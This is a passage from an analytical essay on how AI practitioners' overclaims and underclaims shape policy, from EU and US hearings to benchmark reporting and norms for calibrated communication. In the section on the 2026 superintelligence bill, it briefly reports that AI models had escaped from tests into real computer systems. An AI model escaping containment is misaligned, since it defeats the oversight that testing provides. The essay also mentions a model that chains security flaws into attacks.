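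The list is unusually direct evidence that practitioners' remarks reached the level of a head of government, but officials drew it up months after the speech, in answer to a hostile request, so it may include sources that the speechwriter never saw. ICCL also found a web link in the reply that pointed to ChatGPT. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission was using chatbots in public documents without saying so.

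On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints the opening, in which the scientists called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described its sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They named Amodei, Huang and Altman but left out Bengio, a university professor who had called for a pause in AI development. Three of the Commission's four experts had an obvious financial interest, but a reader of the letter would think all four did.

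A Commission spokesperson replied that it was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The denial is fair, because von der Leyen had said "approach", but the rest of the reply replaced her dated forecast with a remark about the general trend.

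The older forecasts were also fairly recent. In May 2025, the largest available survey of AI researchers still gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Von der Leyen's 2050 date resembles that forecast. If it came from a forecast of that kind, she compared a date for a very demanding standard with a date for a much looser one, and some of the 24-year difference came from the change in standard.

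#### Who was right?

By December 2026, AI had solved a Millennium problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than approaching human reasoning in mathematics. Its results on freelance projects and open-ended research were less consistent. "Approach" reasonably describes this mixed record, so the forecast, read naturally, came true in the year von der Leyen named.

It was still a mild overclaim when she made it. She gave no probability, and the evidence in May 2025 supported "could" much better than "we expect". She was also relying on company leaders, who have tended to forecast dates that are too early.

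The scientists were right that the head of the Commission should have company leaders' forecasts independently checked before repeating them, particularly when the Commission regulates those companies. But they underclaimed when they stressed, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, four months before the letter. That result did not prove that AI would match people at reasoning in general, but it was relevant data.

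The scientists also faulted the executives' remarks for lacking "formal proof", which no forecast can have. And they treated the executives' financial interest as though it settled whether the claims were true. Such an interest is a good reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true.

#### What the statement was for

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen argued for a more flexible budget, saying that 90% of the current one was allocated in advance and that the flexible part was worth less than 4%. Her examples of things nobody could have planned for in 2020 included AI, floods, wildly changing trade rules and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Her case for flexibility would have been just as strong without the two sentences about AI, and the practitioners' claim only illustrated a policy that the Commission wanted for other reasons.

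Kris Shrishak of ICCL and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who both signed the letter, think the influence went deeper. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) points to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to its Apply AI strategy, which asks organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. Similarly, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in a speech endorsing Huang that machines now surpass people in intelligence.

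Their case that hype caused the costs they list is less convincing. The Commission expects its chatbot project to cost about €7 million over three years. It paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024, but that period began before ChatGPT existed, and the contracts cover far more than AI. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, which is a serious burden, though most of that demand came from ordinary cloud services. The EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years is better evidence for their argument, but a government that didn't expect AGI might also want the capacity, to depend less on American companies.

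### Testimony to the US Senate

At hearings, witnesses speak directly to legislators and the transcripts are public, so researchers can compare what witnesses said with what legislators said afterwards. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) makes this comparison for six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

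Leach sorted passages of the testimony by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses kept voicing and senators shared. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building AI that serves American values, and that heavy regulation would help China.

Leach reports that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats, but only one of Leach's two examples supports this. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The other example, Dick Durbin, did hedge. He spoke of "the positive potential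 of AI" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

The largest figure in the hearings came from Stuart Russell, an academic who has warned about AI for years. He estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which is over 200 times the value of the US stock market. Leach notes that Russell gave the senators no evidence for this estimate. One way to reach such a figure is to assume that AGI adds $700 trillion a year to the world economy forever and discount future income at 5%, since 700 / 0.05 = 14,000 trillion. All the uncertainty is in the assumption that world output would grow roughly sevenfold, and a senator who hears only the total can't see that assumption.

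#### Who influenced whom?

Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, but the order of events doesn't always fit. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI at the first hearing, and Rijul Gupta, chief executive of a deepfake-detection company, didn't warn against copying China's regulations until the fifth. The senators may have got these ideas from industry before the hearings. But the genie was a cliché, and rivalry with China had preoccupied Washington long before anyone testified about chatbots.

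The witness list is also more varied than Leach suggests. Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the industry and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but Leach's appendix lists 21 people.

| Witnesses at the six hearings | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology company executives | 8 |
| Academics whom Leach also counts as industry (Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio) | 2 |
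| Others with past or present industry ties (Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders) | 3 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Other academics | 4 |
| State government | 1 |

Executives were the largest group but made up less than half of the total. Gary Marcus is one of the industry's best-known critics, William Saunders had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as CEO.

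Leach follows Emily Bender closely, calling language models "stochastic parrots" and arguing that they only predict and never learn. Leach also writes that AI will never live up to the promises, but claims of this kind have fared badly since 2023. By using the word "(mis)understandings" in the title, Leach assumes that the senators were wrong. They were too credulous about cancer, but they were closer to the truth than Leach in expecting AI to become much more capable.

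Expert testimony had little effect on the one question where practitioners openly disagreed, whether to pause AI development. Bengio and Russell had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and both testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal acknowledged there that experts wanted a pause, but said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach blames the belief that AI is inevitable, which served companies that did not want to stop. That may be so, but Altman had asked the same subcommittee for an agency to license powerful models, and Congress did not create one either. Congress has been slow to regulate technology in general, whichever witnesses it hears.

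### Advisers and studies

Advisers have more influence than witnesses because officials choose advisers intending to follow at least some of what they say. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former head of the software company SAP and long-time chairman of the engineering company Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. On 10 June a group of organisations asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to dismiss him. They argued in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that his conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated". Commission rules require it to ensure that a special adviser's outside activities don't conflict with the job.

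A conflict of interest is a reason to expect bias, but only his advice can show whether he is biased. EUbusiness reported that in November he proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. Siemens sells factory automation, so his critics will notice that he included manufacturing. But the Commission had created the post for industrial AI, so any envoy would have been expected to address manufacturing.

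Scientists have also advised the Commission, with more visible results. In April 2024, a group nominated by Europe's academies recommended a new institute for AI in science (acatech's *We need a new European institute for AI in science* (2024)). In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot virtual institute called RAISE (European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025)). A decision that matches an earlier, specific recommendation is better evidence of influence than most cases offer. But the Commission had requested the advice, so it was already interested in doing something of the kind.

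Studies can spread a claim further than an adviser can because they appear neutral. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. He wrote that teams using the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The press covered the paper widely, and so did *Nature*. The Decoder reports that MIT later publicly distanced itself from the paper because the data could not be trusted.

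For a few months, officials who wanted to fund AI in science could have quoted those figures in good faith. A careful aide would have found a paper from a leading university, submitted to a leading economics journal and reported by *Nature*. Nobody outside the project had examined the data at any of these stages. But the paper can't be the reason Europe wanted its institute, because the academies had recommended one seven months before the paper appeared.

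### The White House sets superintelligence aside

Policymakers also hear practitioners who play AI down. On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed public workshops and a request for comments, according to Inside Privacy. The report drew on expert opinion, as von der Leyen would nine years later, but these experts tended to play AI down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, noted at the time that many of the workshop speakers, especially at the first workshop, urged officials to concentrate on short-term concerns.

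The White House report linked the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and contrasted it with "a more positive view of the future held by many researchers". MIRI, an institute that has long studied this danger, quotes the report's conclusion that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The administration estimated that general AI was decades away, according to Conditt's *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (2016).

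"Decades away" was a fair summary of expert opinion. Researchers surveyed that year thought high-level machine intelligence would not reach a 50% chance of existing for more than 40 years, but they also gave it a 10% chance by 2025. The committee's wording did not allow for that 10% chance, which was too large to ignore, just as a 10% chance of a very large flood would be.

People who quote only the committee's conclusion miss its better argument. It reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified, because the way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security and safety problems AI already posed and to fund research on the long term. If that was right, being wrong about the date would do little harm. The reasoning works for testing and security, but less well for anything that takes a decade to arrange, such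 as an international agreement or a regulator with its own experts.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected immediately, arguing in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House had made weak recommendations about transparency because it underestimated AI. He had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, so he had a stake in the subject, though a much smaller one than a chief executive's. His objection looks stronger now than it would have in 2016.

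It is hard to say that the researchers' dismissal of concerns about superintelligence changed policy, because almost nobody in government was proposing to act on them in 2016. Their reassurance allowed officials to carry on as they were. Claims like this leave little evidence of their influence, since officials don't need to cite an expert when they decide not to draft a law.

### After GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it less of an advance than they had expected from its name. Within days David Sacks, the venture capitalist who led AI policy at the White House, posted a statement on X saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to predictions that one company's model would start improving itself, leave every rival behind and quickly become superintelligent. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the statement under the title *David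 Sacks is correct* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had real evidence. The leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. He pointed out that rivals could not keep leapfrogging a company whose model had taken off. He also acknowledged strong progress and, in a remark quoted by Fortune, called the situation "Goldilocks".

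All of this shows that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but the people he was answering mostly hadn't predicted one by then. *AI 2027*, the best-known such scenario, placed it in 2027, and a disappointing product launch two years earlier can lower confidence in that forecast but can't refute it. GPT-5 wasn't much of a disappointment on METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete, the measure that many specialists trusted most. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that it fell exactly where the existing trend predicted. OpenAI also had a stronger, unreleased model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad a few weeks earlier.

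OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a moderate improvement and promoted it as a breakthrough. Observers who had believed the promotion then mistook the gap between the name and the product for a slowdown in the whole field, so the overclaim helped produce an underclaim. The publication Transformer warned that policymakers would believe progress had slowed and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI.

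Practitioners' claims may have influenced David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, but they gave him a new argument for what he already thought, and White House policy was already settled. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan, which favoured fewer rules and faster building of data centres, came out two weeks before GPT-5.

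Ten months later, in June 2026, the same administration forced Anthropic to block access to its newest models on national security grounds, Hürriyet Daily News reports. His argument gave no reason to expect this. Anthropic and its partners had said that its Mythos model could search huge amounts of code by itself, find unknown security flaws and combine them into attacks. Critics of the industry would call this another boast presented as a warning. Even if they are right, the government took it seriously enough to stop customers from using the product.

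This is the best case here of a practitioner's claim changing a decision, because the officials had been strongly inclined to leave companies alone. Unlike Altman's claims to the Senate, this one concerned an existing model, which outsiders could run to see what it found. Von der Leyen responded at a summit in France, with Amodei in the room, by asking that European citizens and companies be able to use the best models safely. By the end of July, Brussels had a new 38-person team for AI risks, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

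### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

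In September 2026, Sanders promised a ban in response to that month's warnings from people inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon had resigned on 8 September, with Evan Hubinger backing him, and a bill followed before October. Bengio and Russell had given senators much the same warning in person in 2023, but Blumenthal told them that a pause wouldn't happen. The response differed in 2026 partly because the warnings came from employees of the companies concerned, and partly because models had by then escaped from tests into real computer systems. Polls also showed that most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

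Sanders's suspicion of AI companies did not depend on Coxon. He had called for a moratorium on building data centres in December 2025, when his main concerns were jobs, electricity and the power of billionaires. The insiders' warnings seem to have changed what he wanted to restrict. A senator worried about jobs and electricity bills has little reason to single out superintelligence, which doesn't exist and so affects neither. Without the warnings, he would probably still have proposed restrictions, but different ones.

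Hubinger can warn about superintelligence without saying exactly where it begins, but a court needs a definition before it can fine a company. The list of precursor traits is an attempt to provide one, and Reason objected in its headline that the ban would criminalise AI systems that people use today. In November Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That is somewhat easier to define, but AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so legislators would still have to decide how much AI involvement counts as AI building AI.

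## What would calibrated communication look like?

American officials already use laws much older than AI to act against "AI washing", which means misleading customers or investors about a product's or company's use of AI. These laws cover only a small part of what practitioners say. Professional codes cover much more, but hardly anyone enforces them, so practitioners are mostly responsible for keeping their own claims in line with the evidence.

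### Existing rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' own data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation without imposing a penalty. Presto had claimed that its software removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of them.

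The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five AI cases in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its software worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was right 53% of the time on general text.

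All of these companies made checkable statements about existing products. Forecasts are much safer for the speaker. A 1995 law protects listed companies from investors' lawsuits over predictions if they attach suitable warnings. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no sensible buyer relies on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". A judge might well treat that as puffery, whereas a false test score on the same page could get the company into trouble. Neither agency has any reason to pursue people who understate what AI can do.

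It is hard to tell whether these cases deter anyone. The penalties are small compared with the sums that AI companies raise, and companies that quietly rewrite their websites to avoid a case don't appear in the enforcement record. Enforcement also changes with the government. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, one of the five companies from 2024, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency now considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

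The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics tells members to give "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems". Hiding a capability breaks this rule just as inventing one does, so it covers underclaiming as well as overclaiming. But nobody has to join the association to build or sell AI. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional programmers 11 hypothetical workplace dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code had no detectable effect on their decisions. A code may have more effect when an employee can cite it in an argument with a manager, but the experiment did not test this.

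After years of hype about stem cells, which clinics had exploited to sell unproven treatments, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) included public communication in its 2016 guidelines and kept it in the 2021 revision. The guidelines ask researchers to describe their work accurately, including its risks and uncertainties, and to monitor how others present it. *Stem cell hype* (Kamenova and Caulfield, 2015) examined newspaper articles from 2010 to 2013 and found that most of those that gave a date for new therapies put it within ten years. Repeating that count on later articles would help show whether the guidelines worked, though newspapers may have grown more careful for other reasons.

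The closest thing to a documented success comes from British health news, where overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after researchers published a count of them. This suggests practitioners may respond more to having their claims measured than to a code of conduct, though the timing could be a coincidence.

### Reporting what a system did

Most claims about AI's current abilities rest on a test, so the most useful norms concern how people describe tests. Bowman proposed a three-part rule for reporting failures, meant mainly for authors and reviewers. The left-hand column below gives the rule, and the right-hand column adapts it to successes.

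| Reporting a failure (Bowman) | Reporting a success |
|---|---|
| What kind of model failed | What succeeded, including the software around the model and any help from people |
| Whether the model is much less capable than the best current ones | Which people or systems the speaker is comparing it with |
| Whether the testers set out to trick this model or one like it | Whether the test favoured the model, for instance because the company chose the best of several runs |

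Bowman deliberately left out a rule for successes, reasoning that researchers usually repeat a success with the next generation of models but rarely repeat a failure, so reported failures go out of date. This is a good reason to worry more about old failures, but a success can mislead people on the day a company announces it. Under a rule for successes, OpenAI would have had to say whom GPT-4 had beaten on the bar exam, which would have exposed the missing source. Delphi's developers would have had to say that they were comparing it with a poorly instructed GPT-3.

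The rule for failures also has a gap. It would have stopped researchers from citing a 2017 experiment as evidence about "current" systems, but it would not have stopped *The Illusion of Thinking* from misleading people. Apple named its models, they were fairly new, and the Tower of Hanoi is not a trick question. But newspaper readers needed to know that the models had worked without running any code. Anyone reporting a result should therefore state the conditions, such as the tools the model could use, how much effort its settings allowed, and how many attempts it had.

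Bowman proposed his rule in 2021, but many researchers still ignore the point behind it. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit suggests that reviewers don't enforce it. Part of the problem is practical, because testing a new model takes work. Bowman suggested building tools that make it easy to rerun old analyses on newer models.

A researcher talking to a reporter can't recite a list of test conditions. Wilson's *NLP Meets the World* advises researchers to explain what a word such as "reason" means in context, use a plainer word where one exists, and describe the benchmark behind a claim. When a journalist says that a chatbot "thinks", Wilson recommends accepting this as natural shorthand and then explaining the system's limits. That seems sensible, since people also talk about lamps and umbrellas in human terms. Researchers who have to discuss a harmful use of the technology should be ready to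 explain what its developers should have done differently, or why they should never have started.

Wilson adapted this advice from general frameworks for science communication and did not test it. Wilson's evidence that such guides help is that other fields publish and cite them, but this shows only that researchers want them. Describing the benchmark is probably the most valuable part, because a reader who knows what a test involved can at least judge how far the result generalizes. By contrast, replacing human-like words with plain ones made almost no difference to what readers believed in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

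### Saying how sure you are

Practitioners' forecasts usually come with a word instead of a probability, so nobody can score them. Dostert wrote "may well" and Amodei said "could".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the probability words in its reports with numbers. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed volunteers sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%. Printing the numbers next to the words in each sentence helped more than giving readers the list of definitions.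 Budescu and colleagues (2014) later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

If people read news about AI in the same way, a researcher who calls a disaster "very unlikely" and means 1% may leave them thinking the chance is many times higher, and a well-supported "very likely" will sound like little more than a guess. Adding a number, such as "(about 1%)" or "(over 90%)", takes only two words. The experiments also suggest that publishing a glossary of these terms isn't enough.

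Practitioners may fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read statistics such as unemployment figures. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a verbal warning that the number might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while the verbal warning reduced it more.

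So a speaker who gives a range loses little trust, and does better than one who adds "roughly" or "this is uncertain". But the experiments concerned facts about the present, mostly from official sources. Nobody knows the date of AGI the way a statistics office knows the unemployment rate, and readers may react differently when a chief executive gives a range for that date. Even if a range of 2027 to 2060 were well calibrated, they might take it to mean that the executive has no idea.

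A probability also leaves out how good the evidence for it is. The IPCC handles this with a separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Someone in Hubinger's position could say that he puts the risk of extinction above 10% but that the evidence for any particular figure is weak. That would answer much of the complaint that such numbers look more scientific than they are.

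### Interests and corrections

Disclosing financial interests is the most familiar norm, but it may do less good than people expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher. They exaggerated more when the estimators knew this, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt that disclosure entitled them to exaggerate.

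A result about jars of coins may not apply directly to AI policy, and an executive's shares are usually public knowledge anyway. But it suggests that readers still need to check a speaker's claims even when they know the speaker owns shares in the company. A more useful disclosure tells readers what they aren't seeing. METR did this when it disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had kept out of METR's assessment. Readers can take that into account far more easily than a general statement that the two had worked together.

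Speakers also need to correct their mistakes where people can see them. Weil's false post about the Erdős problems disappeared, so new readers were spared, but those who had already seen it got no correction. Companies sometimes change figures without any notice. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had altered scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found five changed measures. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%.

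Two other Anthropic scores went up, but most of the changes favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is a reasonable explanation, but it is also a reason to have published ranges from the start. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves, and they found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in its test of made-up answers.

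Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, defended the late changes as normal, since companies are still settling details in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. This is a good norm because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a company was cheating, and a dated note would have helped both readers and honest companies.

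### One score, written three ways

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and their score depends on whether they finish and how few actions they use.

ARC Prize tests models in two ways, which its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains for Astra's previous version. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, software from the model's provider also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The standard setup is for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for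 it.

The choice of setup greatly affects the score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, which also cost less to run. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort on the standard one. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

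An overclaim might read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra has achieved a perfect score on the hardest test of general intelligence, up from 8% in July. AI now reasons better than people.

The 8% is from GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, on the standard setup, so the comparison counts the software's contribution as the new model's improvement. Journalists made this mistake in September with GPT-6 Astra. TNW had also made it and publicly corrected itself, saying the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous jump.

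The last sentence is also wrong, though there is some support for it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, so if anything the comparison favors humans. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and even ARC Prize, which has an interest in its own benchmark's importance, wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, reports that most users' feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. It can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure.

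An underclaim might read:

> OpenAI's perfect score comes from special software. Without it, the model fails almost a third of the puzzles, so it still can't deal with anything new.

A model loses points for taking too many actions as well as for failing puzzles, so a score of 70.3% doesn't mean that it failed 29.7% of them. The software lets the model keep its own reasoning between moves, as human players do, but doesn't solve the games for it. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). As The Decoder reported, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for everyone to keep comparisons fair. Both were right about what they were measuring. TNW notes that any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, so customers can run the model the same way.

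A calibrated version might read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it used software that preserves its reasoning between moves. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July. The games have fixed rules and goals, so these scores are only weak evidence about open-ended work.

It contains both scores, compares the model with its predecessor on equal terms and limits the conclusion to what the games can test. A writer who wanted to say which company was ahead would need to add that the order depends on which results are used. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, but in the combined results published by ARC Prize, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 100%.

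ARC Prize promised in September to label the two kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains them. But the combined results page gives one number for each model without the setup, and lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. A careful reader who looked only at that page would make the overclaimer's mistake of overlooking the difference in setup.

The calibrated version is about twice as long as the others, which makes it harder to fit in a headline. In the magazine R&D World, Buntz (2026) fitted both September results into one headline, which gave the standard score of 62.7% and then described the model as "near-perfect with custom adapter". ARC Prize had published both scores on the day of the launch, but many outlets still repeated the unfair comparison, so precision at the source was not enough. OpenAI could have made the mistake less likely by naming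 the setup when it wrote in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

### Is accuracy the right aim?

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that people who try to correct hype misunderstand what is wrong with it. They see hype as a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it helps to entrench the AI industry. It concentrates money and power in a few companies, speeds the spread of AI into every sector and leaves the public with little say over where the technology goes. In their view, teaching people to spot false claims does nothing about this. They recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other plans for AI.

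Accurate claims about AI don't settle who should make decisions about it. Von der Leyen's forecast turned out to be roughly correct, but that didn't make company executives the right people to advise the body that regulates them. Even if Altman's claims were perfectly calibrated, he would still run a company with enormous influence over how people work. A town that doesn't want a data centre should be heard without having to prove that AI is useless.

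But critics of AI need to make accurate claims too. Bowman's imaginary managers could see that their hiring software worked, so they had no reason to listen to a critic who told them it understood nothing. Campaigners who call a capable system a fraud risk being ignored for the same reason. Discrediting everyone who makes large claims about AI would also discredit people like Coxon, whose warnings about the industry would be some of the campaigners' best evidence.

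*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines attempts to challenge AI systems. Institutions often began by denying harm or obscuring who was responsible, and after losing in court or promising reform, they often delayed the changes or made only some of them. Accurate evidence alone did not win these disputes. The study warns that campaigners who confine themselves to technical debates may end up arguing on the institution's terms, but it also advises them to document systematically what an AI system does and who built it. Exaggeration would make that record easy to attack.

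The two approaches largely agree on language. *Research as Resistance* (2025), written for researchers who study how people use computers, recommends resisting hype by replacing "AI" with more specific names for its parts. It says this should help people describe a technology's successes as well as its flaws. In 1976, McDermott wanted researchers to rename their routines for much the same reason, though he was not objecting to the power of the AI industry, which barely existed then.

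### What caution might cost

A careful speaker may lose the audience to a bolder one. In a randomised trial of British health press releases, cautious wording did not reduce news coverage. That is fairly reassuring, but university press officers compete mainly with one another, whereas a researcher posting about AI competes with Musk. Coxon's resignation post reached an enormous audience, and a version with a numerical range would probably have reached fewer people.

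Looking for a strategy that would also benefit the individual researcher, Wilson suggests talking about language technology that people already use without thinking of it as AI, such as spam filters, search engines and searchable scans of old books. These examples also show how long research takes to become useful, as do the decades between ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, and today's voice assistants. This approach would suit a feature article or a public lecture better than breaking news, since a reporter asking about the latest model probably doesn't want to hear about older technology.

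Caution is less of a disadvantage when everyone has to practice it. A conference can refuse papers that don't name the model they tested, and a benchmark's owner can refuse to certify a company's score unless the company states the setup whenever it cites the score. A company that did this voluntarily would look worse than its competitors, but it would not be at a disadvantage if they all had to follow the same rule. Nobody could impose such a rule on social media posts, but many of those posts are about scores that somebody else has certified.

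The more serious worry is that these norms would silence early warnings. People with urgent concerns often have incomplete evidence, and a company could use a rule against overclaiming to discipline an employee who speaks up while leaving its own marketing unchanged. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), an essay on teaching people about AI, adds that practitioners with real insight often express it through escalating urgency, comparisons with historical catastrophes and sweeping predictions from personal experience, which can make it "formally identical to hype". Its author admits to having done this. Listeners who judge by tone would therefore dismiss some of the people they most need to hear.

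For this reason, the norms should cover what speakers claim and how confidently they claim it, not their tone. A claim that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe is alarming, but it can be well calibrated. Employees who can't publish their evidence can still say that they can't, and can separate what they saw from what they infer. Coxon knew what his colleagues feared, but he didn't know that AI would soon "hack anything", and his warning would have been nearly as strong without that prediction.

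Patricia Hunt's warning about BPA could have met all of these norms by stating both the harm to mice and how limited the evidence about people was. A parent could have acted on that without waiting for certainty, and the manufacturers would have struggled to call any part of it alarmist.
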